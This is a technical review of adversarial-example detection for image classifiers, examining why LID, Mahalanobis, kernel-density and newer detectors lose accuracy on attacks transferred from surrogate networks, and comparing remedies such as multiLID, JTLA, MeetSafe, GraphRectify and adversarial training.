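Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, measured how transferred attacks change a target's features, using a VGG-19, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. At each layer they examined, they trained a small network for each of ten classes to estimate the probability that an image belongs to that class. They then ran attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label t and calculated

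disruption = p(t | f(x + δ)) − p(t | f(x)),

where f stands for the features at one layer and δ for the change to the image. Attacks on the surrogate's output disrupted the surrogate's last layers most, but not necessarily the target's.

The effect of a transferred attack depended strongly on the surrogate. The largest rise in the probability of the intended label, at any layer of the other networks, was about 40 percentage points for attacks made on VGG-19 and about 80 for attacks made on the DenseNet or the ResNet.

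The contrast is clearer in a second paper from the same group, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020). An iterative attack on the output of a ResNet-50, similar to BIM, caused high disruption in the ResNet's last few layers and very little in a DenseNet-121.

However, disruption does not measure how far an image's features move, because it largely misses movement towards classes other than t. The DenseNet mislabelled 44.7% of these images but gave only 3.0% the intended label. The features of nearly half the images had therefore moved far enough to change the label, mostly towards a class other than t. Neither paper tested whether a detector would have detected this movement.

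A successful attack must move the features in the target's last hidden layer far enough to cross a decision boundary, because the target computes its logits from them. A smaller shift is therefore a better explanation for undetected failed attacks than for undetected successful ones. This fits the CIFAR-10 results of Lu and colleagues, whose LID detector flagged failed attacks less often than successful ones when κ was 20 or more.

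A smaller shift doesn't always produce a more normal score. In the same-model tests on CIFAR-10, LID did best against Carlini–Wagner attacks that stopped just past the boundary. In Ma and colleagues' BIM tests, kernel density instead did better when the attack continued after crossing the boundary. A transferred attack that barely crosses the target's boundary could therefore be easier for LID to detect and harder for kernel density.

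Small shifts in LID are harder to detect because the LID estimate is itself uncertain. *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) gives the variance of the estimate as roughly the square of the true value divided by the number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is about 1.1 for an LID of 5 and about 4.5 for an LID of 20. An attack that raises the LID by 3 would therefore stand out at an LID of 5 but not at 20.

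*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that retested several detectors, reports that LID did relatively well against same-model BIM and PGD attacks. After transfer, it was ineffective against both on CIFAR, while its results for the other attacks stayed comparable. A smaller shift on the target could explain this pattern. BIM and PGD can keep pushing an image after its label has changed, which may take it far past the boundary on the surrogate but not on the target. On MNIST, the review found LID resistant to transferred attacks.

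Chen and Wu suggest that LID did better than Mahalanobis distance on transferred attacks because these attacks lie closer to the clean data but still in regions of higher dimension. LID would detect the higher dimension because it doesn't depend on where the classes lie, while Mahalanobis distance would show only that the input is not far away. They did not measure either property separately.

### A shift in different directions

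Two attacks can move the features equally far and still get very different Mahalanobis scores, because the score gives more weight to movement in directions where clean data vary little.

In the earlier example with two features, the class averages were (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the variances were 1 and 0.01. A same-model attack moved an image of the first class to (3, 0.5), where its squared distance from the second class was 26. Suppose a transferred attack moves the same image to (3, 0.1) instead. The target model makes the same mistake, because only the first feature separates the classes. But the squared distance is now 1²/1 + 0.1²/0.01 = 2, which is the average for clean images with two features.

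The two attacks are at almost the same straight-line distance from the second class average, 1.12 and 1.00. If the features are normally distributed, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at a squared distance of about 6. The detector would then miss an attack at 3 on the first feature unless the attack moved the second feature by more than about 0.22.

Kamoi and Kobayashi showed that a real network has many directions like the second feature. They examined the 512 features in the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and ranked the directions by how much clean data vary along them. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate using only the top nine directions, the same as with all 512, but 20.5% accurate using only the other 503. FGSM attacks varied more than clean images even along directions where clean images hardly vary.

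They then built a detector that ignored the top nine directions and measured distance from one overall average instead of from each class's average. In 23 of 24 same-model tests, its AUC was at most 2.2 points below that of the original Mahalanobis detector. The exception was DeepFool on a CIFAR-100 ResNet, where it scored 73.5% and the original scored 85.3%. The Mahalanobis detector therefore seems to rely mostly on movement that has little to do with the wrong label.

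An attack can fool the target without disturbing its low-variance directions. A same-model attack uses gradients that pass through the target's own weights, and may disturb these directions as a side effect. A surrogate has different weights and different low-variance directions, so attacks made on it may disturb the target's less. But transferred attacks could also disturb the target's directions just as much, since any unfamiliar change to an image might do so. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested no transferred attacks, so this explanation is inferred from how the score works.

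Kernel density would lose less in the two-feature example because it gains little from the second feature. With a bandwidth of 1 and many training images, the same-model attack has a density of about 0.32 and the transferred one about 0.41. Roughly a fifth of clean images of the second class have a density below 0.32, so even the same-model attack would not stand out. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the second feature would matter much more.

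LID should behave similarly, because it also uses straight-line distances. If the nearest neighbours are spread mainly along the first feature, a small displacement along the second hardly changes their relative distances. In a real network, though, small displacements along hundreds of directions can add up, so LID and kernel density may be more sensitive than they are here.

If direction is the main cause, Mahalanobis should lose more than LID. On Chen and Wu's feedback EEGNet, Mahalanobis did lose about twice as much as LID on attacks made on another EEGNet. But when Mao and colleagues switched from attacks made on a ResNet to attacks made on a ShuffleNet, the two detectors lost about the same amount.

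Inkawhich and colleagues show in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* that transferred attacks can move features without moving them towards a chosen class. Attacks designed to change a surrogate's early layers caused little disruption in deeper layers but still made the target err often. The researchers concluded that the changes grow as they pass through the network, though not in a way specific to the intended class. They also tried an attack that ignored labels and pushed the surrogate's features as far as possible from their original values. With the DenseNet as the surrogate, this attack was slightly better than any other at making VGG-19 err.

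The 2026 batch tests are also consistent with transferred attacks moving features in a different way from direct attacks. SAMMD missed most transferred AutoAttack batches, but statistics for the spread and stability of the same features flagged nearly all of them. None of these experiments measured displacement along the low-variance directions.

### A rule fitted to the training attacks

A detector may combine the scores badly even when they contain clear evidence of an attack. The earlier LID example had two layers, with weights of 0.2 and 1, and a constant of −6. The estimated attack probability was 5% for a clean input with scores of 5 and 2, and 95% for a same-model attack with scores of 5 and 8.

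Suppose a transferred attack scores 8 at the early layer and 4 at the later one. Then z = −6 + 1.6 + 4 = −0.4, which gives a 40% probability of an attack, so a detector with a 50% threshold accepts the input. With weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −10, the probabilities would be 5% for the clean input, 95% for the training attack and 88% for the transferred attack, and the detector would catch both attacks. But it could not learn to use the early layer from the training data, because that layer's score was the same for clean inputs and training attacks.

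If this explanation is right, results on the same images should change when only the training attacks change. They did in Mao and colleagues' experiment, where LID did 14 points better on the same DeepFool images after training on FGSM than after training on BIM. Their own explanation is that LID and Mahalanobis scores vary greatly between attacks, so a detector learns the traits of the attack it has seen instead of traits all attacks share.

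If this explanation is right, a detector that uses a single score should also lose little performance, because it has no weights to get wrong. Cohen and colleagues found this for LID when they changed the attack method. Goibert and colleagues, who trained their detectors only on clean data, judged that LID and Mahalanobis generalised well to transferred attacks.

A badly fitted rule can't account for the losses Chen and Wu found. Their detectors also used a single score, yet LID and Mahalanobis did much worse after transfer, and training on a surrogate's attacks hardly helped.

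An AUC below 50% means that a score has reversed direction, and attacks tend to look less suspicious than clean inputs. Dropout uncertainty reversed for the long version of BIM after training on FGSM, and for some of Chen and Wu's transferred attacks. A score can also reverse without training, as the fixed rule that treats a low largest logit as suspicious did for PGD on ImageNet.

Reversals can be harder to spot when a detector combines scores from several layers. Suppose that two layers' scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the detector weights them equally because the training attacks raised both by 2. If a transferred attack raises one score by 2 and lowers the other by 2, the changes cancel and the AUC is 50%. A detector that subtracted one score from the other would have an AUC of 98% on the same attack. The AUCs near 50% that Mao and colleagues report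 therefore don't prove that the scores contained no evidence of the attacks.

LID can also discard evidence before the detector applies its rule, because it averages over the neighbours. Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, but so do neighbours at 1.82, 1.82, 1.82 and 4. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper kept the separate distance ratios and replaced logistic regression with a random forest. With these changes, detection of same-model attacks was nearly perfect on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They argue that a linear rule is unnecessarily weak and that the choice of layers matters greatly.

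However, a more flexible rule could also fit the quirks of the attacks it was trained on more closely. We can't tell from good results on same-model attacks which effect would be larger for transferred attacks.

### Real patterns of the wrong class

A transferred attack might also escape detection because it gives the target model good evidence for the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything that improves accuracy. Two networks trained on similar images are likely to learn similar patterns, so an attack that alters them can fool both.

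Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any number f(x) computed from an image x, not only for the output of a hidden layer. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the most harmful change allowed to each image. If the average is 0.5 and the attacker can lower y·f(x) by 0.8 on every image, the average drops to −0.3, so the feature is useful but non-robust.

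To test the idea, they slightly altered each training image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then gave the image that label. Almost every image in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them.

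| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong label fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the hardest test because the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that learned to label all pictures of dogs as cats would fail on ordinary dogs.

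Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that faint traces of robust patterns could account for at least 23.5 of the roughly 88 percentage points of accuracy with random labels. This alternative explanation is weaker for the last row, where robust patterns should lower the accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues also connected the patterns to transfer by training five architectures on images altered using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made on the ResNet-50.

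Some attacks fool one network but rarely transfer to others. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that push one ResNet-18 towards a wrong label while pushing ten others towards the right one. With changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, these attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the first network and 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on Nakkiran's images, labelled with the wrong class, was 2.5% accurate on normal images, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD images, so Nakkiran's attacks contained little that helps to recognise the wrong class.

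In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such attacks exist and noted that their failure to transfer strengthens the link between transfer and real patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that non-robust patterns are related to the robust ones that people recognise, and uses this to design targeted attacks that transfer well.

Attacks that transfer may therefore tend to contain real patterns of the wrong class, because attacks that exploit one network's quirks would fail on the target. The features the target computes for such an image might then lie among those of real examples of that class. Kernel density would be normal, the Mahalanobis distance to that class would be small, and LID would be low because the image sits inside a single cluster. Retraining the detector would not help, since its scores would contain no evidence of the attack.

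Mao and colleagues illustrate this failure with a diagram in which an attacked image lies among the clean data while an unusual clean image lies far away. The LID and Mahalanobis detectors flag the clean image and accept the attacked one. The diagram does not show measured data.

The shared space that Tramèr and colleagues measured describes which changes alter both networks' labels, but not where the target's features end up, so it doesn't establish whether a detector would miss the attack.

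Inkawhich and colleagues' attacks on intermediate layers come closer to a direct test. They make the surrogate's features resemble those of the intended class, and they also caused high disruption throughout the target model. When transferred between the ResNet-50 and the DenseNet-121, an attack on five layers and the output produced the intended label 57.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the attack on the output alone.

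But features may still be abnormal for the class the classifier assigns them to, as the same-model attack's features were in the two-feature example.

Ilyas and colleagues' theoretical model shows how a detector could miss such an attack completely. In their model, each class forms a Gaussian cloud, and attacks exploit directions in which a small change to the input greatly changes its Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the two class averages are (0, 0) and (0, 0.4), with the same variances of 1 and 0.01 as before. Moving an image from one average to the other takes a change of only 0.4 in the second feature, and the image's Mahalanobis distance to the wrong class is then zero. The low-variance direction identifies the class in this example, whereas such directions contributed little to classification in Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet.

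The detection results don't support the extreme version of this explanation, in which successful transferred attacks always look normal. If that were true, detectors would flag successful attacks less often than failed ones. Lu and colleagues' LID detector did flag them less often on MNIST at κ = 40, but it flagged them more often on CIFAR-10 when κ was 20 or more. LID also missed all 29 successful Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, which fits the idea of a filter, but those images may already have been close to the target model's decision boundary.

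An attack that looks normal to one network may still look abnormal to another. Pang and colleagues designed attacks to have a normal kernel density on the surrogate, but kernel density on the target could still detect some of them. The detector in *LiBRe* separated transferred attacks from clean images almost perfectly, so those attacks did produce detectable differences in the target.

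## Can a detector be made to work whatever model the attack came from?

Possibly, but few detectors have been tested on attacks made on a model other than the target. The detector in *LiBRe* remained effective against attacks from another ResNet, and the new batch tests in *USAD* kept their power on attacks from three other networks. On attacks from a ShuffleNet, the performance of Mao and colleagues' learned detector fell less than that of LID and Mahalanobis, but it did poorly when the ShuffleNet was the target and the attacks came from the other network. Training on a surrogate's attacks hardly helped Chen and Wu's LID and Mahalanobis detectors. Other remedies should in theory cope better with a new source model, but the researchers who proposed them tested them on attacks made on the target itself.

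| Remedy | What it might fix | Tests on transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the detector to clean data only | a rule that suits only the training attacks | LID and Mahalanobis, between small networks of the same design |
| Keep each neighbour's distance | evidence that LID loses by averaging | none by its designers |
| Combine density with other scores | attacks that one score misses | none by its designers |
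| Read the image itself | attacks that barely shift the target's features | few, and mostly with mixed designs |
| Use a sturdier classifier | attacks that succeed | a benchmark of 13 black-box attacks |

A detector that withstands transferred attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Fitting the detector to clean data only

A detector fitted without attacks can't overfit to them. The simplest way to build one is to use a single layer's score, but that gives up whatever the other layers could add. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, found a way to combine many layers without learning weights from attacks. Their detector, JTLA, works in five steps:

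1. In each layer, it finds the k clean images nearest to the input and counts how many belong to each class.
2. It compares these counts with the usual ones for clean images that have the same label from the target. The difference is T = Σᵢ kᵢ · ln( kᵢ / (k·πᵢ) ), where kᵢ is the number of neighbours from class i and πᵢ is that class's usual share.
3. It converts T into a p-value, the share of clean images with that label whose T is at least as large.
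4. It adds up the logarithms of the p-values from all layers and pairs of layers, a procedure called Fisher's method. This gives a combined value q for the assigned label.
5. It repeats the calculation for every other class that the image might really belong to. The final score is the logarithm of the largest q for another class divided by the q for the assigned label.

Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of an image labelled "dog" are usually eight dogs, one cat and one bird. A clean "dog" image whose neighbours are seven dogs, two cats and one bird has a T of 0.45, which is unremarkable. An attacked cat image labelled "dog", whose neighbours are three dogs, six cats and one bird, has a T of 7.81. If only 1% of clean "dog" images have a T that high, the attacked image's p-value is 0.01. If it also looks like an ordinary cat, q is large for "cat" and small for "dog", and the final score is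 high.

The p-values put all layers on one scale, so an unusual result in any layer counts as evidence. In the earlier logistic regression example, a transferred attack raised an early layer's score, which the training attacks had never changed, and the detector gave that layer too little weight. JTLA would give it the same weight as any other layer.

Fisher's method assumes that the layers are independent, which they are not. It still did better than two alternatives that don't need this assumption in most of Raghuram and colleagues' comparisons. The false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the assumption, because the threshold comes from the scores of clean images.

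Using more layers also helped, or at least did little harm. Raghuram and colleagues measured average precision, which is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over the possible detection rates. For weak PGD attacks on an SVHN network, it was 73.8% with all layers and 63.5% with the logits alone. For Carlini–Wagner attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, it was 96.6% either way. But Cohen and colleagues' FGSM-trained LID detector did worse on every new attack when it used all layers. This difference supports the view that the detector's learned weights were the problem.

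Raghuram and colleagues also compared JTLA with LID and Mahalanobis when the training and test attacks differed. They trained LID and Mahalanobis on Carlini–Wagner attacks with κ between 0 and 22, then tested all the detectors on PGD attacks with budgets between 1/255 and 9/255. JTLA and Mahalanobis did best on CIFAR-10, and JTLA did best on SVHN. When they swapped the attacks, Mahalanobis did poorly. JTLA again did best on SVHN but came second on CIFAR-10 to a detector that measures how adding noise to the image changes the logits. LID did poorly in both tests.

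The paper calls this experiment "attack transfer", but both attacks came from the target model and only the method changed. The experiment therefore shows that JTLA avoids one known weakness of the older detectors, but it doesn't test whether JTLA withstands attacks from a new source network. Chen and Wu's detectors had no layer weights to overfit, and they still lost much of their AUC on transferred attacks. If a transferred attack gives the image mostly neighbours from the wrong class in every layer, JTLA will not flag the image as unusual.

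Training a detector without known attacks can also lower its accuracy. Mahalanobis did better than JTLA when the test used unfamiliar images instead of attacks. Mahalanobis had trained on examples from half of the unfamiliar classes, and the test used the other half, so in that case training on known anomalies helped it detect new ones.

### Keeping the distance to each neighbour

The detector that Lorenz and colleagues built in 2022 to avoid LID's averaging is called multiLID. It keeps a separate value for each neighbour:

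multiLID(x)ᵢ = −ln( rᵢ / r_k ).

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the values 1.39, 0.69, 0.29 and 0. Neighbours at 1.82, 1.82, 1.82 and 4 give 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 and 0. Both sets have an LID of 1.7, but multiLID can distinguish them. With 20 neighbours in each of 13 layers, the detector has 260 numbers per image, which a random forest uses to classify the image.

MultiLID did much better than LID on the kind of attack it had trained on. On an ImageNet WideResNet, LID with logistic regression had an AUC of 60.3% for DeepFool and 62.0% for Carlini–Wagner, while multiLID reached 100% for both. Lorenz and colleagues noted that they had tested each attack separately at fixed settings, and said they did not claim to have solved the problem.

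Their tests on new attack methods explain this caution. The next table gives averages, in per cent, over the five attacks each detector was not trained on. Both detectors used a random forest, and half of the test images were attacks, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Training attack | CIFAR-10: LID, AUC | CIFAR-10: multiLID, AUC | CIFAR-10: multiLID, accuracy | ImageNet: LID, AUC | ImageNet: multiLID, AUC | ImageNet: multiLID, accuracy |
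|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77.0 | 94.3 | 75.8 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 51.7 |
| BIM | 97.1 | 97.4 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| PGD | 96.5 | 96.9 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 80.2 | 69.4 |
| AutoAttack | 83.8 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 64.7 | 67.4 | 66.2 |
| DeepFool | 95.4 | 95.1 | 74.8 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 94.0 | 94.4 | 73.3 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 56.8 |

Keeping the distances separate raised the AUC substantially in only one case, after FGSM training on CIFAR-10. It lowered the AUC by 7 points after PGD training on ImageNet and made little difference in the other cases. Most of the advantage on familiar attacks therefore did not carry over to new ones.

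The ImageNet averages also combine very different results for different attacks. When trained on PGD, multiLID had an AUC of 100% on BIM and AutoAttack but 51.4% on FGSM. When trained on FGSM, it performed near chance on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

Detectors sometimes had a high AUC but low accuracy. The DeepFool-trained multiLID detector had an AUC of 100% on PGD images from ImageNet, but an accuracy of 50.6%. It scored practically every attacked image above every clean one, but its threshold put almost all the images, clean and attacked, on the same side. A threshold set on clean images could have separated them. This is an easy change, and it might also recover some detections on transferred attacks.

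The random forest did help with reversed scores. With logistic regression in its place, the DeepFool-trained multiLID detector had an AUC of 0.2% on the same PGD images. This is probably because logistic regression can treat only one end of each value's range as suspicious, while a forest can flag both unusually high and unusually low values.

All of these attacks came from the network whose features the detector used. A transferred attack might leave a pattern in the separate distances that is lost when LID averages them. But the forest might instead have learned details that only same-model attacks share, which is a serious concern given the weak results on new methods.

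### Combining density with other scores

*MeetSafe* (Stenhuis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a density score with two others. The density score adapts to how closely clean images are spaced around the input, whereas kernel density uses one bandwidth everywhere. MeetSafe measures the distance from the input to each of its eight nearest clean images, scaling each feature by its variance. If a neighbour is closer to the input than to its own eighth-nearest image, MeetSafe uses the larger distance, which evens out chance variation. The density is 1 divided by the average of these distances. MeetSafe repeats the calculation on random subsets of the features and combines the results.

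The second score, feature squeezing, measures how much the target's output changes when the image is blurred or reduced to fewer shades of colour. The third, whitening, measures how much the pixels vary along directions in which clean images hardly vary. MeetSafe fits a mixture of eight Gaussians to the three scores of clean images. It flags any input that fits the mixture worse than 90% of clean images do, so its false-alarm rate is about 10%.

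The detector still depends partly on attacks, although none go into the mixture. To save time, it uses only ten hidden units from a random pool of up to 500, choosing those that FGSM attacks on the target disturb most. A transferred attack might disturb other units.

The table shows the share of images classified correctly for three ResNet-50 networks trained with reverse cross-entropy, Pang and colleagues' method. About half of the inputs were attacks.

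| Dataset and attack | MeetSafe | Kernel density with dropout | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 92.6 | 81.8 | 54.5 | 63.9 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 78.5 | 78.5 | 51.3 | 75.6 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 95.3 | 97.5 | 93.6 | 65.9 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 95.3 | 96.0 | 46.8 | 94.5 |
| STL-10, FGSM | 73.7 | 57.1 | 51.1 | 63.5 |
| STL-10, DeepFool | 61.2 | 61.1 | 51.5 | 52.4 |

MeetSafe was clearly better than kernel density against FGSM on the two colour datasets, but not against DeepFool. On an STL-10 network with ordinary training, its accuracy was only 52.0% for FGSM, 54.0% for DeepFool and 53.1% for Carlini–Wagner.

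Part of the weakness on STL-10 comes from the test. When the network already mislabelled a clean image, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner could leave it unaltered, but the image still counted as an attack. The network in the table labelled 61.4% of clean STL-10 images correctly, so even a perfect detector could have reached only about 81% on DeepFool. Detection still fell 20 points short of that limit.

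Density was also less useful than whitening. Removing the whitening score lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 23 points for FGSM, 19 for Carlini–Wagner and 15 for DeepFool. Removing the density score lowered it by 5 points for Carlini–Wagner and 12 for DeepFool, and raised it by 3 for FGSM. Stenhuis and colleagues did not test attacks made on a surrogate model, but the whitening score is computed only from the pixels, so a transferred attack couldn't evade it just by leaving the target's features undisturbed.

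### Reading the image instead of the features

A detector that uses only the image gives that image the same score whichever classifier the detector protects. The surrogate can still affect the result, because attacks on different networks change the pixels differently. The attack method also matters. Karkar and colleagues trained a detector on FGSM attacks that used only the statistics of natural photographs, and it recognised BIM well but performed near chance on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

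Such a detector also can't distinguish attacks that fool the target from attacks that fail, so it would flag both at about the same rate. If 365 of 1,000 transferred attacks succeed and the detector flags 90% of each group, it stops about 329 errors and discards about 572 correct labels.

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes two recent detectors that rely less on the target's features. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) amplify fine detail in the image, where traces of an attack tend to show, and use information from reconstructed edges. Han, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare the target's output with that of a second model. This should work well when an attack fools only one of the two models, but an attack that transfers easily may fool both in the same way, leaving no disagreement to detect.

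In *AEGIS*, the detector's AUC hardly changed when the attacks came from a DenseNet instead of a ResNet, which is encouraging. But both surrogates are convolutional networks, and a wider range of architectures would make a stronger test.

### Reusing a detector on a new target

GraphRectify itself answers a different question, which is how to keep a detector after its owner replaces the classifier.

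The detector takes features from four stages of the old network and converts each into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. It measures how similar the nodes are, lets each node's numbers mix with those of similar nodes, and computes a probability of attack from the result. When a new network arrives, Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep this part fixed. They train only a new conversion into nodes and a small correction:

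corrected node = new node + 0.1 · tanh( R(new node, old node) ),

where R is a small network and the old node comes from running the same image through the old classifier. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can change each number by at most 0.1.

GraphRectify was compared with two baselines. The first, direct transfer, runs the old detector on the new network's features without further training. The second trains a detector of the same design from scratch on the new network. The figures are AUCs in per cent, averaged over three datasets, four attacks and five amounts of training data.

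| Old network → new network | Direct transfer | Trained from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-34 | 44.4 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 31.1 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-18 → MobileNetV2 | 14.1 | 78.1 | 85.0 |
| All three | 29.9 | 84.0 | 87.7 |

Direct transfer did worse than guessing, but it is a weak baseline. MobileNetV2's features had different dimensions from the old network's, so direct transfer converted them with random weights. The attacks were also designed to lower the detector's score, which can push the AUC below 50% by itself. Training from scratch is the more informative comparison, and GraphRectify beat it by 3.7 points overall.

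GraphRectify's advantage over a detector trained from scratch depended on the amount of new training data. With 1% of the data, GraphRectify had an AUC of 76.4%, against 78.9% for the detector trained from scratch. It led from 5% upwards and reached 91.8% with all the data. It gained most on SVHN, with 93.8% against 81.9%, while on STL-10 it needed a quarter of the data to take the lead. GraphRectify must also run every input through both the old and the new classifier, which adds computation.

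Vashagh and Razavi-Far generated the test attacks on the new target model. Their results therefore suggest that an owner can replace a classifier and keep the detector, but they don't show how well the detector handles attacks generated on a surrogate.

### Using a sturdier classifier

An operator could instead make the classifier harder to fool. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks, which don't use the target's internals, on ImageNet classifiers. Some transfer images from a surrogate, some query the target repeatedly, and some do both. The attacks did poorly even against simple adversarially trained models. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fooled an undefended classifier 87.39% of the time but one with a defence from 2020 only 2.17% of the time.

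By these figures, a detector would have to catch nearly all successful attacks to match the defended classifier. Of 1,000 LGV attacks on the undefended classifier, about 874 would succeed, and a detector that caught 90% of those would miss about 87. The defended classifier would mislabel only about 22 without any detector.

In Stenhuis and colleagues' tests, however, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 93.2% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.1% to 61.2% on STL-10. An operator who can't accept such a loss, or can't retrain the classifier, may still prefer a detector.

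Attackers can also use adversarially trained models as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues found that this raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points. The BASES attack combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights based on the target's outputs. With adversarially trained surrogates, its success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

A surrogate doesn't seem to need much robustness. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and used models from across the ranking as surrogates for nine attacks. The surrogate's rank had no significant effect on how well its attacks transferred. The two findings are compatible because Djilani and colleagues tested whether robust surrogates help at all, while the 2025 paper compared defended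 surrogates with one another.

A more robust target model also makes detection harder to measure. If 2.17% of attacks succeed, a detector that catches every successful attack but can't tell failed attacks from clean images has an overall AUC of only about 51%.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector that works equally well on attacks from every model may raise too many false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector flags 90% of attacks and 5% of clean inputs. It then raises about 500 false alarms for every attack, so fewer than two in 1,000 of its alarms are real.

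To raise only one false alarm per attack caught, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 clean images. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, too few to measure such a rate reliably.

AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. For this reason, Raghuram and colleagues replaced the full AUC with average precision and the area under the part of the curve where false-alarm rates are below 20%. But the lowest share of attacks in their tests was 0.5%, fifty times as high as one in 10,000.

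A stricter threshold may help less than it seems. In Li and colleagues' 2021 review, LID caught 22% of Carlini–Wagner attacks made directly on a CIFAR-10 target model at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, that would still mean about 455 false alarms for every attack caught.

How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends on what it does with flagged inputs. One that sends them to a slower second classifier could tolerate far more than one that rejects them or pays a person to review each one. A more robust classifier leaves fewer harmful attacks for the detector to catch but may not reduce the detector's false alarms. If every attack were LGV and 2.17% of them succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 23,000 false alarms for each attack that fooled the classifier.
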